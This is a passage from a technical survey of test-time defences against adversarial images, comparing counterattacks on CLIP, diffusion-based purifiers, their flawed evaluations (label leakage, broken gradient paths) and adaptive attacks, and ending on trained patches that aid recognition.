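MAC also measures how badly each copy is corrupted. It counterattacks harder when geometric and colour changes move the embedding a lot, whereas TTC acts when faint noise moves it too little. Both signals can be present in the same image, because a rotation changes the alignment of the pixels and faint noise doesn't. The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* compares the two measures on 20 datasets. MAC's measure rose steadily with the attacker's budget on all of them, while TTC's rose, fell or levelled off depending on the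 dataset, so TTC's is a poor guide to how strong an attack was.

The difference between TTC and MAC was largest under a longer attack. With 100 steps of PGD at 4/255, average accuracy on ten fine-grained datasets was 6.8% for TTC and 33.7% for MAC when both counterattacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255. Much of MAC's effect depends on its rotations, shifts and rescaling. Without them, its score at its standard counterattack budget of 8/255 fell from 45.2% to 6.0%.

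### Fitting the strength to the attack

A defender does not know the attacker's budget, or whether there was an attack at all. A correction of one fixed strength is therefore bound to be wrong for many inputs. Suppose that CLIP answers correctly as long as an embedding lies within 1 unit of where it started. A weak attack moves it by 2 units and a strong one by 5, and the defender can push it straight back:

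| Correction | Clean image | After the weak attack | After the strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 2 units off, wrong | Back at the start, right | Still 3 units off, wrong |
| 5 units | 5 units off, wrong | 3 units too far, wrong | Back at the start, right |

Xing and colleagues raised the number of counterattack steps in TTC from two to five when they tested a budget of 4/255, because two were too few. With five steps, clean accuracy fell from 49.4% to 34.0% on ImageNet and from 83.4% to 64.7% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds. They advise using no more than three steps if the attack is unknown, which gives less protection against strong attacks.

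Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, estimate the right strength separately for each input. They build on an existing correction that adds Gaussian noise to several copies of the image, averages the copies' embeddings to get an anchor A, and moves the original embedding to

E(x) + α · (A − E(x)).

With α = 1 the result is the anchor, and with a larger α it lies beyond the anchor on the same line. The noise level σ used for the anchor determines how far the correction reaches. When Malik and colleagues varied σ, small values worked best against weak attacks and larger ones were needed against strong attacks, but clean accuracy fell as σ grew.

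ReACT-CLIP chooses σ from the pattern that false stability produces. It measures how far the embedding moves under weak noise (d_low) and under strong noise (d_high), then computes the relative increase:

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low.

An attacked image moves little under weak noise and a lot under strong noise, so its r is high. Neither distance on its own put the different attack budgets in order, but r generally grew with the budget. Malik and colleagues attacked images from one dataset at four budgets, found the best σ for each, and fitted a straight line:

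σ = 0.03 + 0.042 · r.

If weak noise moves an embedding by 0.2 and strong noise moves it by 0.3, then r = 0.5 and σ = 0.051. If strong noise moves it by 0.5 instead, r = 1.5 and σ = 0.093. The line relating σ to r stays the same for all other datasets and budgets.

The formula gives a small correction even at r = 0, which could make a correct prediction wrong, so ReACT-CLIP uses a separate test to determine whether to apply it. Because clean and weakly attacked images have similar values of r, the test also shifts the image slightly and measures how much the class probabilities change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. ReACT-CLIP corrects the image only if r plus this divergence exceeds a threshold.

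Against ten-step PGD, ReACT-CLIP kept an average accuracy of about 60% over 12 datasets at every perturbation budget from 1/255 to 16/255, while the accuracy of the other defences fell sharply. Malik and colleagues state that the attacker computes the perturbation before the defence acts and does not observe the defence.

### A probe implanted in the network

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the decision about when to act by editing CLIP itself. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model respond in a chosen way to a chosen trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but in this method, called BaP, the defender plants one triggered by the trace that adversarial attacks leave inside the network.

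The edit changes one weight matrix W in the sixth layer of the image network:

1. Attack 1,000 ImageNet images with PGD and record the average change in the activations that enter W.
2. Keep the part of this change that lies along directions clean images hardly use. This gives the trigger direction t.
3. Choose an output direction y that clean images also hardly use. Wang and colleagues derive it from an arbitrary phrase, "a white teapot".
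4. Replace W with W + y·tᵀ/‖t‖².

An activation equal to t now produces the extra output y, and an activation perpendicular to t produces nothing extra. This is the smallest change to W that has this effect, and computing it takes 2.7 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues set the length of t to 5 and the length of y to 40, so the edit amplifies any activation along the trigger direction eightfold. A component of 0.25 along that direction adds 2.0 to the response, enough to exceed the detection threshold of 1.93. They chose this threshold so that 95% of clean ImageNet images in a calibration set would fall below it. Replacing the teapot with a sports car, a chair or a cat made almost no difference.

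BaP corrects only the images that it flags. It takes two gradient steps that move the embedding away from its current position, exactly as in TTC, and then one step that moves the activations towards those typical of clean images. Removing the two TTC steps lowered average accuracy under attack from 52.3% to 22.3%. BaP therefore escapes the attack in the same way as TTC, and its advantage comes from better detection and the final repair step.

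### The defences on the same tests

Wang and colleagues compared BaP with several other defences. The strongest of these was R-TPT, a 2025 method by Sheng and colleagues that adjusts the text prompt instead of the image. It makes 64 altered copies of the image and takes one gradient step on the prompt to make CLIP more confident about individual copies. It then combines the predictions, giving less weight to copies whose embeddings lie far from the rest.

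The first two columns of numbers below are averages over 16 datasets. The attack labelled AutoAttack is only one of the four attacks in the standard AutoAttack test. It is a 50-step version of PGD aimed at specific wrong classes. The times are averages over equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255, general objects | AutoAttack, 4/255, fine-grained classes | Time per image |
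|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3 ms |
| Hedge Defense | 61.0% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 187 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 34 ms |
| Anti-adversary layer | 61.2% | 34.4% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 32 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 28.4% | 42.8% | 176 ms |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 35.3% | 17.4% | 31 ms |

At 1/255, BaP's average accuracy is only 1.1 points higher than R-TPT's, and R-TPT did better on nine of the 16 datasets, including ImageNet, where it scored 51.0% and BaP 39.6%. One of BaP's larger wins came on PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which undefended CLIP scores 48.4%, no better than guessing. Without PCAM, BaP's average lead shrinks to 0.3 points. At 4/255, BaP was ahead on general objects, but R-TPT was well ahead on fine-grained classes, scenes and specialised images. BaP's clearest advantage is speed, since it takes 3.75 ms on a clean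 image and 57 ms on an attacked one. Its average time therefore depends on how many inputs the system flags, which attackers can also target.

TTC's accuracy varies so much between tests that a single figure is a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, TTC kept an average accuracy of 22.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. In those by Wang and colleagues, it kept less than 1% in every category. The two groups appear to have used different versions of both CLIP and the attack. TTC was also sensitive to its own settings in Kim and Um's tests. On the largest version of CLIP they used, its accuracy was 4.6% with a counterattack budget of 4/255, 0.8% with 8/255 and 25.8% with 16/255.

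The anti-adversary layer's 34.4% is harder to explain, because in principle the layer cannot change a prediction. Xing and colleagues adapted it to CLIP by increasing the similarity between the image and the best-matching prompt. This should not change the answer either, but they also measured a gain, from 2.7% to 12.0%. Large steps could be the cause, as in the occasional label changes that Croce and colleagues saw, but whether this happens in CLIP is an open question. The gain almost vanished under AutoAttack.

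BaP succeeded at classification but did little to restore captions. Wang and colleagues attacked 100 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and had LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP's image network, caption them. A language model scored how closely the captions matched those for the clean images. The attacks reduced the score from 100 to 21.1 and 19.1, and BaP raised these scores only to 24.6 and 23.6.

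### Label leakage

ATAC's accuracy is higher under attack (80.9%) than on clean images (60.2%). Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy when measured properly, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged, and any image the system already gets wrong then counts as a successful attack.

The excess comes from label leakage. The evaluator uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label that the defence can use. PGD raises the loss on the true label of every image, including images that CLIP already gets wrong. If CLIP mistakes a beagle for a basset hound, the attack still pushes the embedding away from "beagle". A defence that detects this push and reverses it moves the embedding towards "beagle" and corrects the answer.

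The published figures give a lower limit on the size of the effect. ATAC classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly, while CLIP without a defence classified 62.6% of clean images correctly. So at least 18 of every 100 images were ones that CLIP misclassified when clean but ATAC classified correctly after an attack. The effect is greatest on Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. CLIP's clean accuracy there is 15.3%, but ATAC scored 65.6% under attack, so the effect is at least 50 points.

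Su and Balogh noticed the anomaly and suspected that the attack relied too much on the true label. To test this, they varied how much the attack depended on it, using six datasets:

| Attack | ATAC's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, budget 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 81.4% |
| The same, stopped as soon as CLIP's answer is wrong | 54.1% |
| Moving the embedding as far as possible, without using any label | 37.5% |
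| Aiming for a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

ATAC did worse the less the attack used the true label. The first row shows most clearly that something is wrong with the test. A budget of 127.5/255 is half the brightness range, enough to turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier should do better than chance. A larger budget also permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so it cannot raise true robust accuracy. Yet ATAC's accuracy rose, because the larger perturbation carried a clearer trace of the label.

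Su and Balogh report that the anomaly disappeared completely under the attacks that used less label information. Their figures show one exception, on a dataset of textures, where ATAC still scored 49.7% under the attack that stops early, compared with 38.5% on clean images. Attacking only the images that the complete system gets right, and counting all the others as errors, would be a simple way to remove the problem.

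Other defences show milder signs of the same problem. On a dataset of aircraft models, BaP scored 22.4% under attack and 20.7% on clean images, and MAC scored 31.3% and 28.0% with the largest version of CLIP. Kim and Um interpret MAC's result as exceptional robustness, but label leakage is a likelier explanation. Label leakage can also affect a defence whose robust accuracy stays below its clean accuracy, because some of the images it classifies correctly under attack may be ones it would get wrong without the attack. ReACT-CLIP's nearly constant 60% accuracy from 1/255 to 16/255 should also be checked for leakage, since a stronger attack leaves a clearer trace for the defence to use.

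### Attacks that take the defence into account

Su and Balogh also designed two adaptive attacks against ATAC and two against TTC, all with a budget of 4/255. Both ATAC attacks use EOT. Lure makes the embeddings of the altered copies drift in a consistent but wrong direction, so that the defence applies a correction that leads to a wrong answer. Avoid keeps the drifts scattered so that the defence does nothing. One TTC attack limits how far the counterattack can move the embedding, and the other tries to keep the image from looking falsely stable.

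| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Lure | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 7.2% | 24.3% |

These are averages over six datasets. The individual results are consistent with a sample of only 240 images per dataset, but the drop is far too large for the sample size to matter. Avoid worked less well against ATAC because its two aims conflict. Raising the loss on the true label makes the drifts line up.

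Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining robustness as nontrivial and add that attacking it takes more computation than attacking TTC. The difference is small in absolute terms, since an attack takes about 0.65 seconds per image for ATAC and 0.15 for TTC. Adversarial fine-tuning is a fairer comparison. On the same six datasets, a fine-tuned version of CLIP called PMG-AFT had an average accuracy of 7.6% under ordinary ten-step PGD, about the same as ATAC's under Lure. ATAC's clean accuracy was much higher, at 57.3% compared with 34.1%. ATAC may therefore offer a better balance than fine-tuning, but more than nine in ten attacks succeed at this level of robustness.

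Wang and colleagues tested BaP on ImageNet at 1/255 with an attack that raises the classification loss while keeping the probe's response low. It maximises

loss − β · max(0, p − 1.93),

where p is the probe's response and β sets how much effort goes into hiding from it. Accuracy was 39.6% with β = 0, 34.0% with β = 0.01, 27.2% with β = 0.1 and 34.7% with β = 1. At the highest setting, the attacker spent so much effort on hiding that the attack itself became weaker, and even CLIP without the defence kept 2.6% accuracy.

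This attack accounts for the edited network and the detector, but not for the correction after detection. An attacker could also compute gradients through BaP's three correction steps, average over their random starting points, and look for images that are still misclassified after correction. Two of those steps are the same as TTC's, and TTC lost nearly all its accuracy once attackers accounted for them. An attack that included the correction would therefore probably lower the 27.2% further.

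Kim and Um's adaptive attack on MAC includes the whole defence. It runs every step when computing the answer, averages over random copies, and uses BPDA with the identity to compute gradients. The identity is a crude replacement because each copy goes through four counterattack steps. Computing gradients at the intermediate images, or through the steps themselves, might make the attack stronger.

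## Purification with generative models

Purification does to the image itself what BaP's last step does to CLIP's activations, using a generative model to make it more typical of clean data. Developers usually train the purifier without reference to any classifier or attack, so an operator can put it in front of an existing classifier and hope that it also works against new attacks. (The same process can strip out perturbations that people add to their own images for protection.)

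Yoon, Hwang and Lee's score-based purifier, one of the earlier ones, moves an image in small, noisy steps towards more typical images. Croce and colleagues' attack with true gradients, described earlier, lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 69.7% to 33.7%. With PGD and EOT, *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later reported 37.65%, and *TARO* reports 37.27%. Later evaluations also found lower robust accuracy for the diffusion purifiers that followed.

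### How a diffusion model cleans an image

To train a diffusion model, developers add Gaussian noise to images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to undo it. The trained model can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) adapts this process into a purifier called DiffPure, which works in two stages.

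The first stage adds noise to the attacked image xₐ, up to a chosen time t*:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · n.

Here n is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) falls from 1 towards 0 at a rate set by the noise schedule β. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, which brings α to about 0.9. This shrinks the pixel values to 95% of their size and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models commonly use a brightness scale from −1 to 1, where a perturbation of 8/255 changes each pixel by at most 0.063, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the attack's maximum change to a pixel.

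The second stage runs the model backwards from t* to 0 by solving

dx = −½β(t) [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw,

where dt is a small negative time step and dw is fresh random noise. The network's output s(x, t) estimates the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, which points towards more typical ones. The classifier then labels the final image.

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much washes out the features that identify the class. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This does not guarantee that any particular image returns to its class. They also proved that, with high probability, the purified image x̂ satisfies

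‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where x is the clean image, δ is the attacker's perturbation, and γ is half the integral of β up to t*. C₁ depends on the number of pixel values and C₂ on the size of the score.

The last two terms grow with the amount of noise, which favors a small t*. However, the bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖, so it cannot be used to show that purification brings an image closer to the clean one. In the CIFAR-10 setting above, the second term alone is at least 26, while a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of only 3.5.

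Li and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy using a faster version of DiffPure with five denoising steps. Increasing the noise from 100 to 150 steps lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89% and raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02%. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that robust accuracy is highest at a moderate amount of noise. Less noise makes it easier for the attacker to compute gradients, and more noise causes the classifier to make too many mistakes on clean images.

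### DiffPure under successive attacks

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Computing gradients through the denoising steps in the usual way takes too much memory, because every intermediate result must be stored. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs the same amount of memory regardless of the number of steps. The recovered gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors are small, and later researchers found that errors in the gradient made the attack weaker than it appeared.

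Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the use of attacks designed for adversarially trained models. They attacked DiffPure using PGD with EOT and measured 46.84% robust accuracy, according to Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They computed gradients with a surrogate that approximates the long denoising process. Lee and Kim also proposed an improved purifier, but Räber and colleagues point out that they tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, not with one designed for the new method.

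Li and colleagues computed the full gradient by checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the others. Huanran Chen and colleagues had already done this in 2023 and measured 53.52% accuracy, but they used too few attack steps or noise draws. Li and colleagues used 200 PGD steps with 20 draws per step, and accuracy fell to 45.83%. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the steps gave 46.16%, so extending the same search would probably not have strengthened the attack. With 100 denoising steps, the attack needs 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 passes through the diffusion network for each image.

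DiffBreak, which Kassis, Hengartner and Yu presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses low-frequency perturbations, which vary gradually across the image. It limits them by LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look, rather than by the change to each pixel. In *TARO*'s tests, a version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy under this attack across three trials of 64 images each.

That zero is not directly comparable to the other figures, because the attacker is allowed to change a pixel by more than 8/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares DiffBreak with a PGD attack limited to 4/255, after matching the two attacks' LPIPS distances. Both attacked photographs through a substitute purifier. DiffBreak fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of the images and the PGD attack did so on 63.6%, so DiffBreak's advantage may come largely from its looser limit.

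| Evaluation | Attack | Gradients through the purifier | Limit | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA result listed by Li and colleagues | BPDA | Replaced by an approximation | 8/255 | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 8/255 | 70.64% or 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 8/255 | 46.84% or 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD with EOT, 200 steps | Full, by checkpointing | 8/255 | 45.83% |
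| Yuezhang and Wei | PGD, attacker knows the noise | Computed for the same noise as in the test | 8/255 | 23.7% |
| DiffBreak, tested in *TARO* | Low-frequency, with EOT | Attack on the complete system | LPIPS | 0.0% |

Where the table gives two figures, Li and colleagues quote the second. The difference probably comes from the size of the classifier.

Longer denoising contributes little to these results. Li and colleagues also tested DDIM, a denoising method that adds no fresh noise and can take large steps. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 DDIM steps and 41.41% with one. More steps therefore increase the computation an attack needs without much reducing its chance of success.

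### Randomness

Yuezhang and Wei obtained the 23.7% accuracy in the table by fixing the purifier's noise and letting the attacker compute the perturbation with the same noise. With fresh noise, accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports 16.8% in a similar test and concludes that diffusion purifiers evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove adversarial perturbations.

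Yuezhang and Wei attribute the gap between known and unknown noise to gradient masking. They argue that EOT optimizes a perturbation to work on average, whereas the test uses a single draw of the noise. They measured an average correlation of only 0.08 between perturbations computed for two different draws. EOT raised the correlation with the best perturbation for a given draw to 0.17. They predict that attacks with a higher correlation, perhaps from EOT with many more draws, would lower accuracy further.

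Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because unpredictable noise can make the attacker's task harder even with perfect gradients, as in the linear example. Li and colleagues' finding that doubling the number of EOT draws made almost no difference also suggests this. The 45.83% is therefore a better estimate for an attacker who gets one attempt, and the 23.7% shows how much the purifier achieves without unpredictable noise.

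An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly is more likely to succeed. A perturbation that succeeds on one draw in four has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

### What happens to the perturbation

Yuezhang and Wei found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean ones, rather than back towards them. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the clean images rose from 1.08 to 3.64, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A measure of structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew on ImageNet, with other attacks and with DDIM.

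Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own noise. Yuezhang and Wei took many slightly altered versions of an image, at an average distance of 1.004 from their centre. Purifying all the versions with the same noise reduced this distance to 0.241, while using fresh noise each time increased it to 3.282. The purifier therefore gathers nearby inputs around the purified version of the clean image, whose position depends on the noise. The classifier is correct if that purified image falls in the right class and the gathered images stay on the same side of the decision boundary.

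They describe this effect by a compression rate,

CR = ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where g is the purifier with its noise fixed, and they average over small random perturbations δ. A rate of 0.25 means that a perturbation is a quarter as long after purification. More noise steps compress more, and accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise rises accordingly:

| Noise steps | Compression rate | Accuracy when the attacker knows the noise |
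|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

The compression rate also predicts accuracy under attack fairly well, without the need to attack the purifier. At a rate of 0.231, the purifier shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to about 1.8/255 before it reaches the classifier. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone can withstand around each purified image, and predicted an accuracy of 26.0%, close to the measured 23.7%. For two other ways of running the diffusion model, they predicted 40.9% and 10.6% and measured 34.9% and 10.9%. One likely reason for the two overestimates is that the rate is an average over random directions, whereas an attacker can choose the directions the purifier compresses least.

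A simple case shows why some directions survive. Suppose images follow a Gaussian distribution and the purifier takes one step of size h along the score. A change in a direction where images have variance σ² then shrinks by a factor of

1 − h/σ².

If h = 0.01, the purifier shrinks a change in a direction with variance 0.0125 to 20% of its size, while a change in a direction with variance 1 keeps 99%. Changes that are rare in natural images therefore shrink much more than common ones. This could explain why DiffBreak's gradual changes in brightness and colour survive purification.

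*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found smoothing instead of reversal, using a different test. It added five patterns of random noise to a photograph, purified each version, and checked how every pixel responded. Relatively few pixels stayed close to their purified values for the original photograph. At many others, the purified value shifted in the same direction whether the noise had brightened or darkened the pixel. This suggests that purifiers often redirect perturbations instead of undoing them.

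The test is less reliable for random purifiers than for fixed filters because it compares all five results with the same baseline, an average over only ten purification runs. If chance makes the baseline too dark at some pixel, all five results will look brighter there, even if the purifier does not redirect anything.

### Why BPDA works poorly on diffusion purifiers

The identity function is a reasonable replacement for a blur or JPEG compression when an attacker computes gradients. A diffusion purifier, however, makes large, structured changes even to clean images, and it shrinks some of the attacker's changes far more than others. The identity gives the attacker no information about which changes will survive, so the perturbation may consist mainly of changes that the purifier removes.

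*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows the difference in transfer tests, with all attacks computed on a substitute diffusion purifier. With a budget of 4/255, BPDA with EOT fooled the system on 77.6% of photographs when the defence was an averaging filter, 54.2% when it was JPEG compression and 15.8% when it was DiffPure. An attack that used gradients through the substitute's three denoising steps fooled the DiffPure system on 63.6%.

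Randomness accounts for part of BPDA's failure. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Yuezhang and Wei measured accuracy at 63.7% under BPDA with fresh noise and 59.0% after adding EOT. When the attacker knew the noise, BPDA reduced accuracy to 29.5%. The identity approximation therefore gives a useful attack direction for a known noise draw, but that direction rarely works for other draws.

### Training the purifier on attacked images

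DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has only ever seen clean images with noise added. Li and colleagues argue that attacked images still differ from clean ones after a moderate amount of noise, so the model starts denoising from inputs it was not trained for. Their purifier, ADBM, learns to go directly from a noisy attacked image to the clean one. During training, its input at step t is

xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · n + cₜ · δ, with cₜ = α_T(1 − αₜ) / [√αₜ(1 − α_T)],

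where T is the step at which denoising starts. The coefficient cₜ gives the perturbation δ its full weight at step T and falls to zero at step 0. The network learns to predict the noise together with a share of δ, so each denoising step removes some of both.

Li and colleagues compute δ with three steps of PGD against the classifier. They hold the noise and the time t fixed because the perturbations would otherwise be too weak to learn from. Fine-tuning the diffusion model this way takes about a tenth as many steps as its original training and leaves the classifier unchanged.

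The ADBM paper compares its method with other defences on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack against the adversarially trained classifier and its own 200-step PGD attack with EOT against the purifiers. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
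| Score-based purifier | 87.93% | 37.65% | 36.87% | 57.81% |
| DiffPure, five DDIM steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, five DDIM steps | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM outperforms DiffPure by a modest 4.4 points on average, and individual results vary by about two points between runs. The comparison with adversarial training matters more to an operator choosing a defence. Adversarial training is much better against the attack used in training, but the purifiers are more robust to the other two.

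Purifiers also did well against attackers who had no access to gradients. On SVHN, DiffPure kept 92.97% accuracy under RayS and 92.15% under Square Attack, compared with 75.16% and 67.23% for a strong adversarially trained classifier. Perturbations that Li and colleagues transferred from the undefended classifier also had little effect. Attacks computed through a substitute purifier were much more effective, succeeding 63.6% of the time without access to DiffPure.

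### Purification by optimisation at test time

Instead of running a diffusion model backwards once, a purifier can use it to define an objective and adjust the image to improve it. The general form is

minimise over x: ‖x − xₐ‖² / (2σ²) + λ · R(x).

The first term keeps x close to the attacked image xₐ, and R(x) is lower for images that are more typical under the diffusion model. The weight λ and the scale σ set the balance between the two. Score-Opt, a 2023 method by Boya Zhang and colleagues, repeatedly adds noise to the image, denoises it, and moves the image towards the result. AAOpt, from 2025, adds a second model that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like, so that the difference between x and xₐ resembles an attack rather than a change in content.

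TARO, by the designers of AAOpt, uses several noise levels in each step. Denoising from a high level removes most of the attack but also loses detail, while denoising from a low level preserves more of both. The two-level version, TARO-2, moves the image towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

where u_c is the coarse result from high noise and u_f the fine result from low noise. With γ = 1, the target is the fine result. In most tests the designers used γ = 1.4, which goes further in the same direction. If a pixel is 0.40 in the coarse result and 0.50 in the fine one, its target is 0.54. TARO-2-AA adds AAOpt's model of perturbations.

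The method is slow because each prediction in its main test averaged 20 random runs of 20 steps each. A single run of five steps on 128 CIFAR-10 images took 1.38 seconds on an A100 GPU. If time grows in proportion to the total number of steps, the full procedure would take nearly two minutes for the same images.

### The broken gradient path in CLIPure

Purifiers of this kind are easy to test incorrectly, because the purifier itself computes gradients. Suppose it starts at z₀ = xₐ and takes T steps of the form

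zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η∇L(zₜ),

where L is the purifier's objective and η is the step size. A small change to zₜ then changes zₜ₊₁ by the factor

I − η∇²L(zₜ),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. The attacker has to multiply these factors over all T steps to find out how a change in the input affects the final image.

For example, suppose z is a single number and L(z) = ½k(z − m)², so the purifier pulls z towards m. Each step multiplies the attacker's change by 1 − ηk. After five steps, 3% of the change is left if ηk = 0.5, and 95% if ηk = 0.01. In an image, k varies with direction, so the attacker should use directions where k is small.

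By default, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, treats the inner gradient ∇L(zₜ) as a constant when it computes the attacker's gradient. Every factor then becomes I, as if all changes passed through the purifier unaltered, and the attack accidentally becomes BPDA with the identity. EOT does not help, because averaging incomplete gradients still gives an incomplete gradient. The evaluator has to set create_graph to true to include the second derivatives.

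*TARO* applies this correction to CLIPure, a defence for CLIP by Mingkun Zhang and colleagues (2025). CLIPure optimises either a cosine similarity in CLIP's embedding space or a diffusion-based objective. Zhang and colleagues had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% for the first version and 88.0% for the second on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Both fell to 0.0% when gradients were passed through the inner loop. The correction comes from the designers of a competing method, but their motives matter little here because every misclassified image within the budget is direct evidence against the defence.

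### TARO under a stricter test

In their main test on CIFAR-10, TARO's designers used 20 steps of PGD with 20 EOT draws and a budget of 8/255. They did not pass gradients through the whole loop but used a one-step approximation. They then ran a stricter test on 128 images, using AutoAttack with EOT and gradients through the entire optimisation:

| Defence | Main test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
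| Score-Opt | 64.96% | 74.22% |
| AAOpt | 85.12% | 85.54% |
| TARO-2 | 88.27% | 71.09% |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91% | 87.50% |

TARO-2 lost 17 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain, and ended up below the older Score-Opt. TARO-2-AA kept its accuracy, but its lead over AAOpt is only two or three images. It also scored 90.10% under DiffBreak, on 64 images per trial.

The other three scores rose under the supposedly stricter test, so the second attack was probably no stronger than the first against these defences. Small samples may explain part of the rise. Lee and Kim had already found that AutoAttack with EOT is weaker than PGD with EOT against defences that use randomness, and Li and colleagues confirmed this. The 87.50% figure may therefore be partly due to the choice of attack.

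Li and colleagues' result for Score-Opt strengthens this doubt. Using full gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 draws, they measured a robust accuracy of 13.28% at the same budget, compared with 74.22% in the stricter test. They used a larger classifier and possibly different settings for Score-Opt, but these differences probably don't explain a 61-point gap. Running the same 200-step attack through TARO-2-AA's complete loop would test its robustness more convincingly.

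## Perturbations trained in advance for recognition and fairness

Purifiers and counterattacks have to correct an image without access to its true label. The task is easier for someone who knows the label and can act before the camera takes the picture. For example, the owner of a landing pad can paint it with a pattern that a drone's vision model recognises in fog. A company that runs a face-analysis model can also use labelled photographs to train a perturbation that makes the model's errors depend less on gender, then apply it to new, unlabelled photographs.

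In both cases, most of the computation happens in advance. The experiments mostly deal with bad weather, awkward camera angles and biased training data rather than attackers.

### Patches and textures for known objects

An attack looks for a perturbation that raises the classifier's loss on the true label y. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, look instead for one that lowers it:

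δ = argmin L(f(x + δ), y).

They point out that a designer who controlled every pixel could simply write the label into the image. In practice the designer controls only the object, so they restrict the change to a printed patch on the object or to the texture of its surface. They train one patch for each class:

1. Take training images of that class, such as tigers.
2. Paste the patch onto each image at a random position, size and angle.
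3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels, and take a small step that lowers the loss.
4. Repeat with new images and placements.

To train a texture, Salman and colleagues render a 3D model of the object in random positions against random backgrounds. As in EOT, the random placements produce a texture that works under many viewing conditions. The renderer has no usable gradient, so they borrow BPDA's idea and compute the gradient from an approximation that tracks where each point of the texture appears in the image and ignores the lighting.

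On ImageNet, a patch covering 5% of the image raised a standard classifier's accuracy by 26.3%. Salman and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the patched images, at five levels of severity. A patch of the same size raised accuracy on the corrupted images by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although they had trained neither the patch nor the classifier on these corruptions. QR codes were much harder to read under the same conditions. Patches made from the training image in each class that was easiest for the classifier also helped less than the trained patches.

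The patches also worked on real objects. Salman and colleagues printed four of them on an inkjet printer, taped them to household objects, and photographed each object with a phone from 18 positions:

| Object | Correct without the patch | Correct with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 4 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

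The racing car accounts for more than half of the total gain, and the differences for the coffee pot and the plane are only three photographs each.

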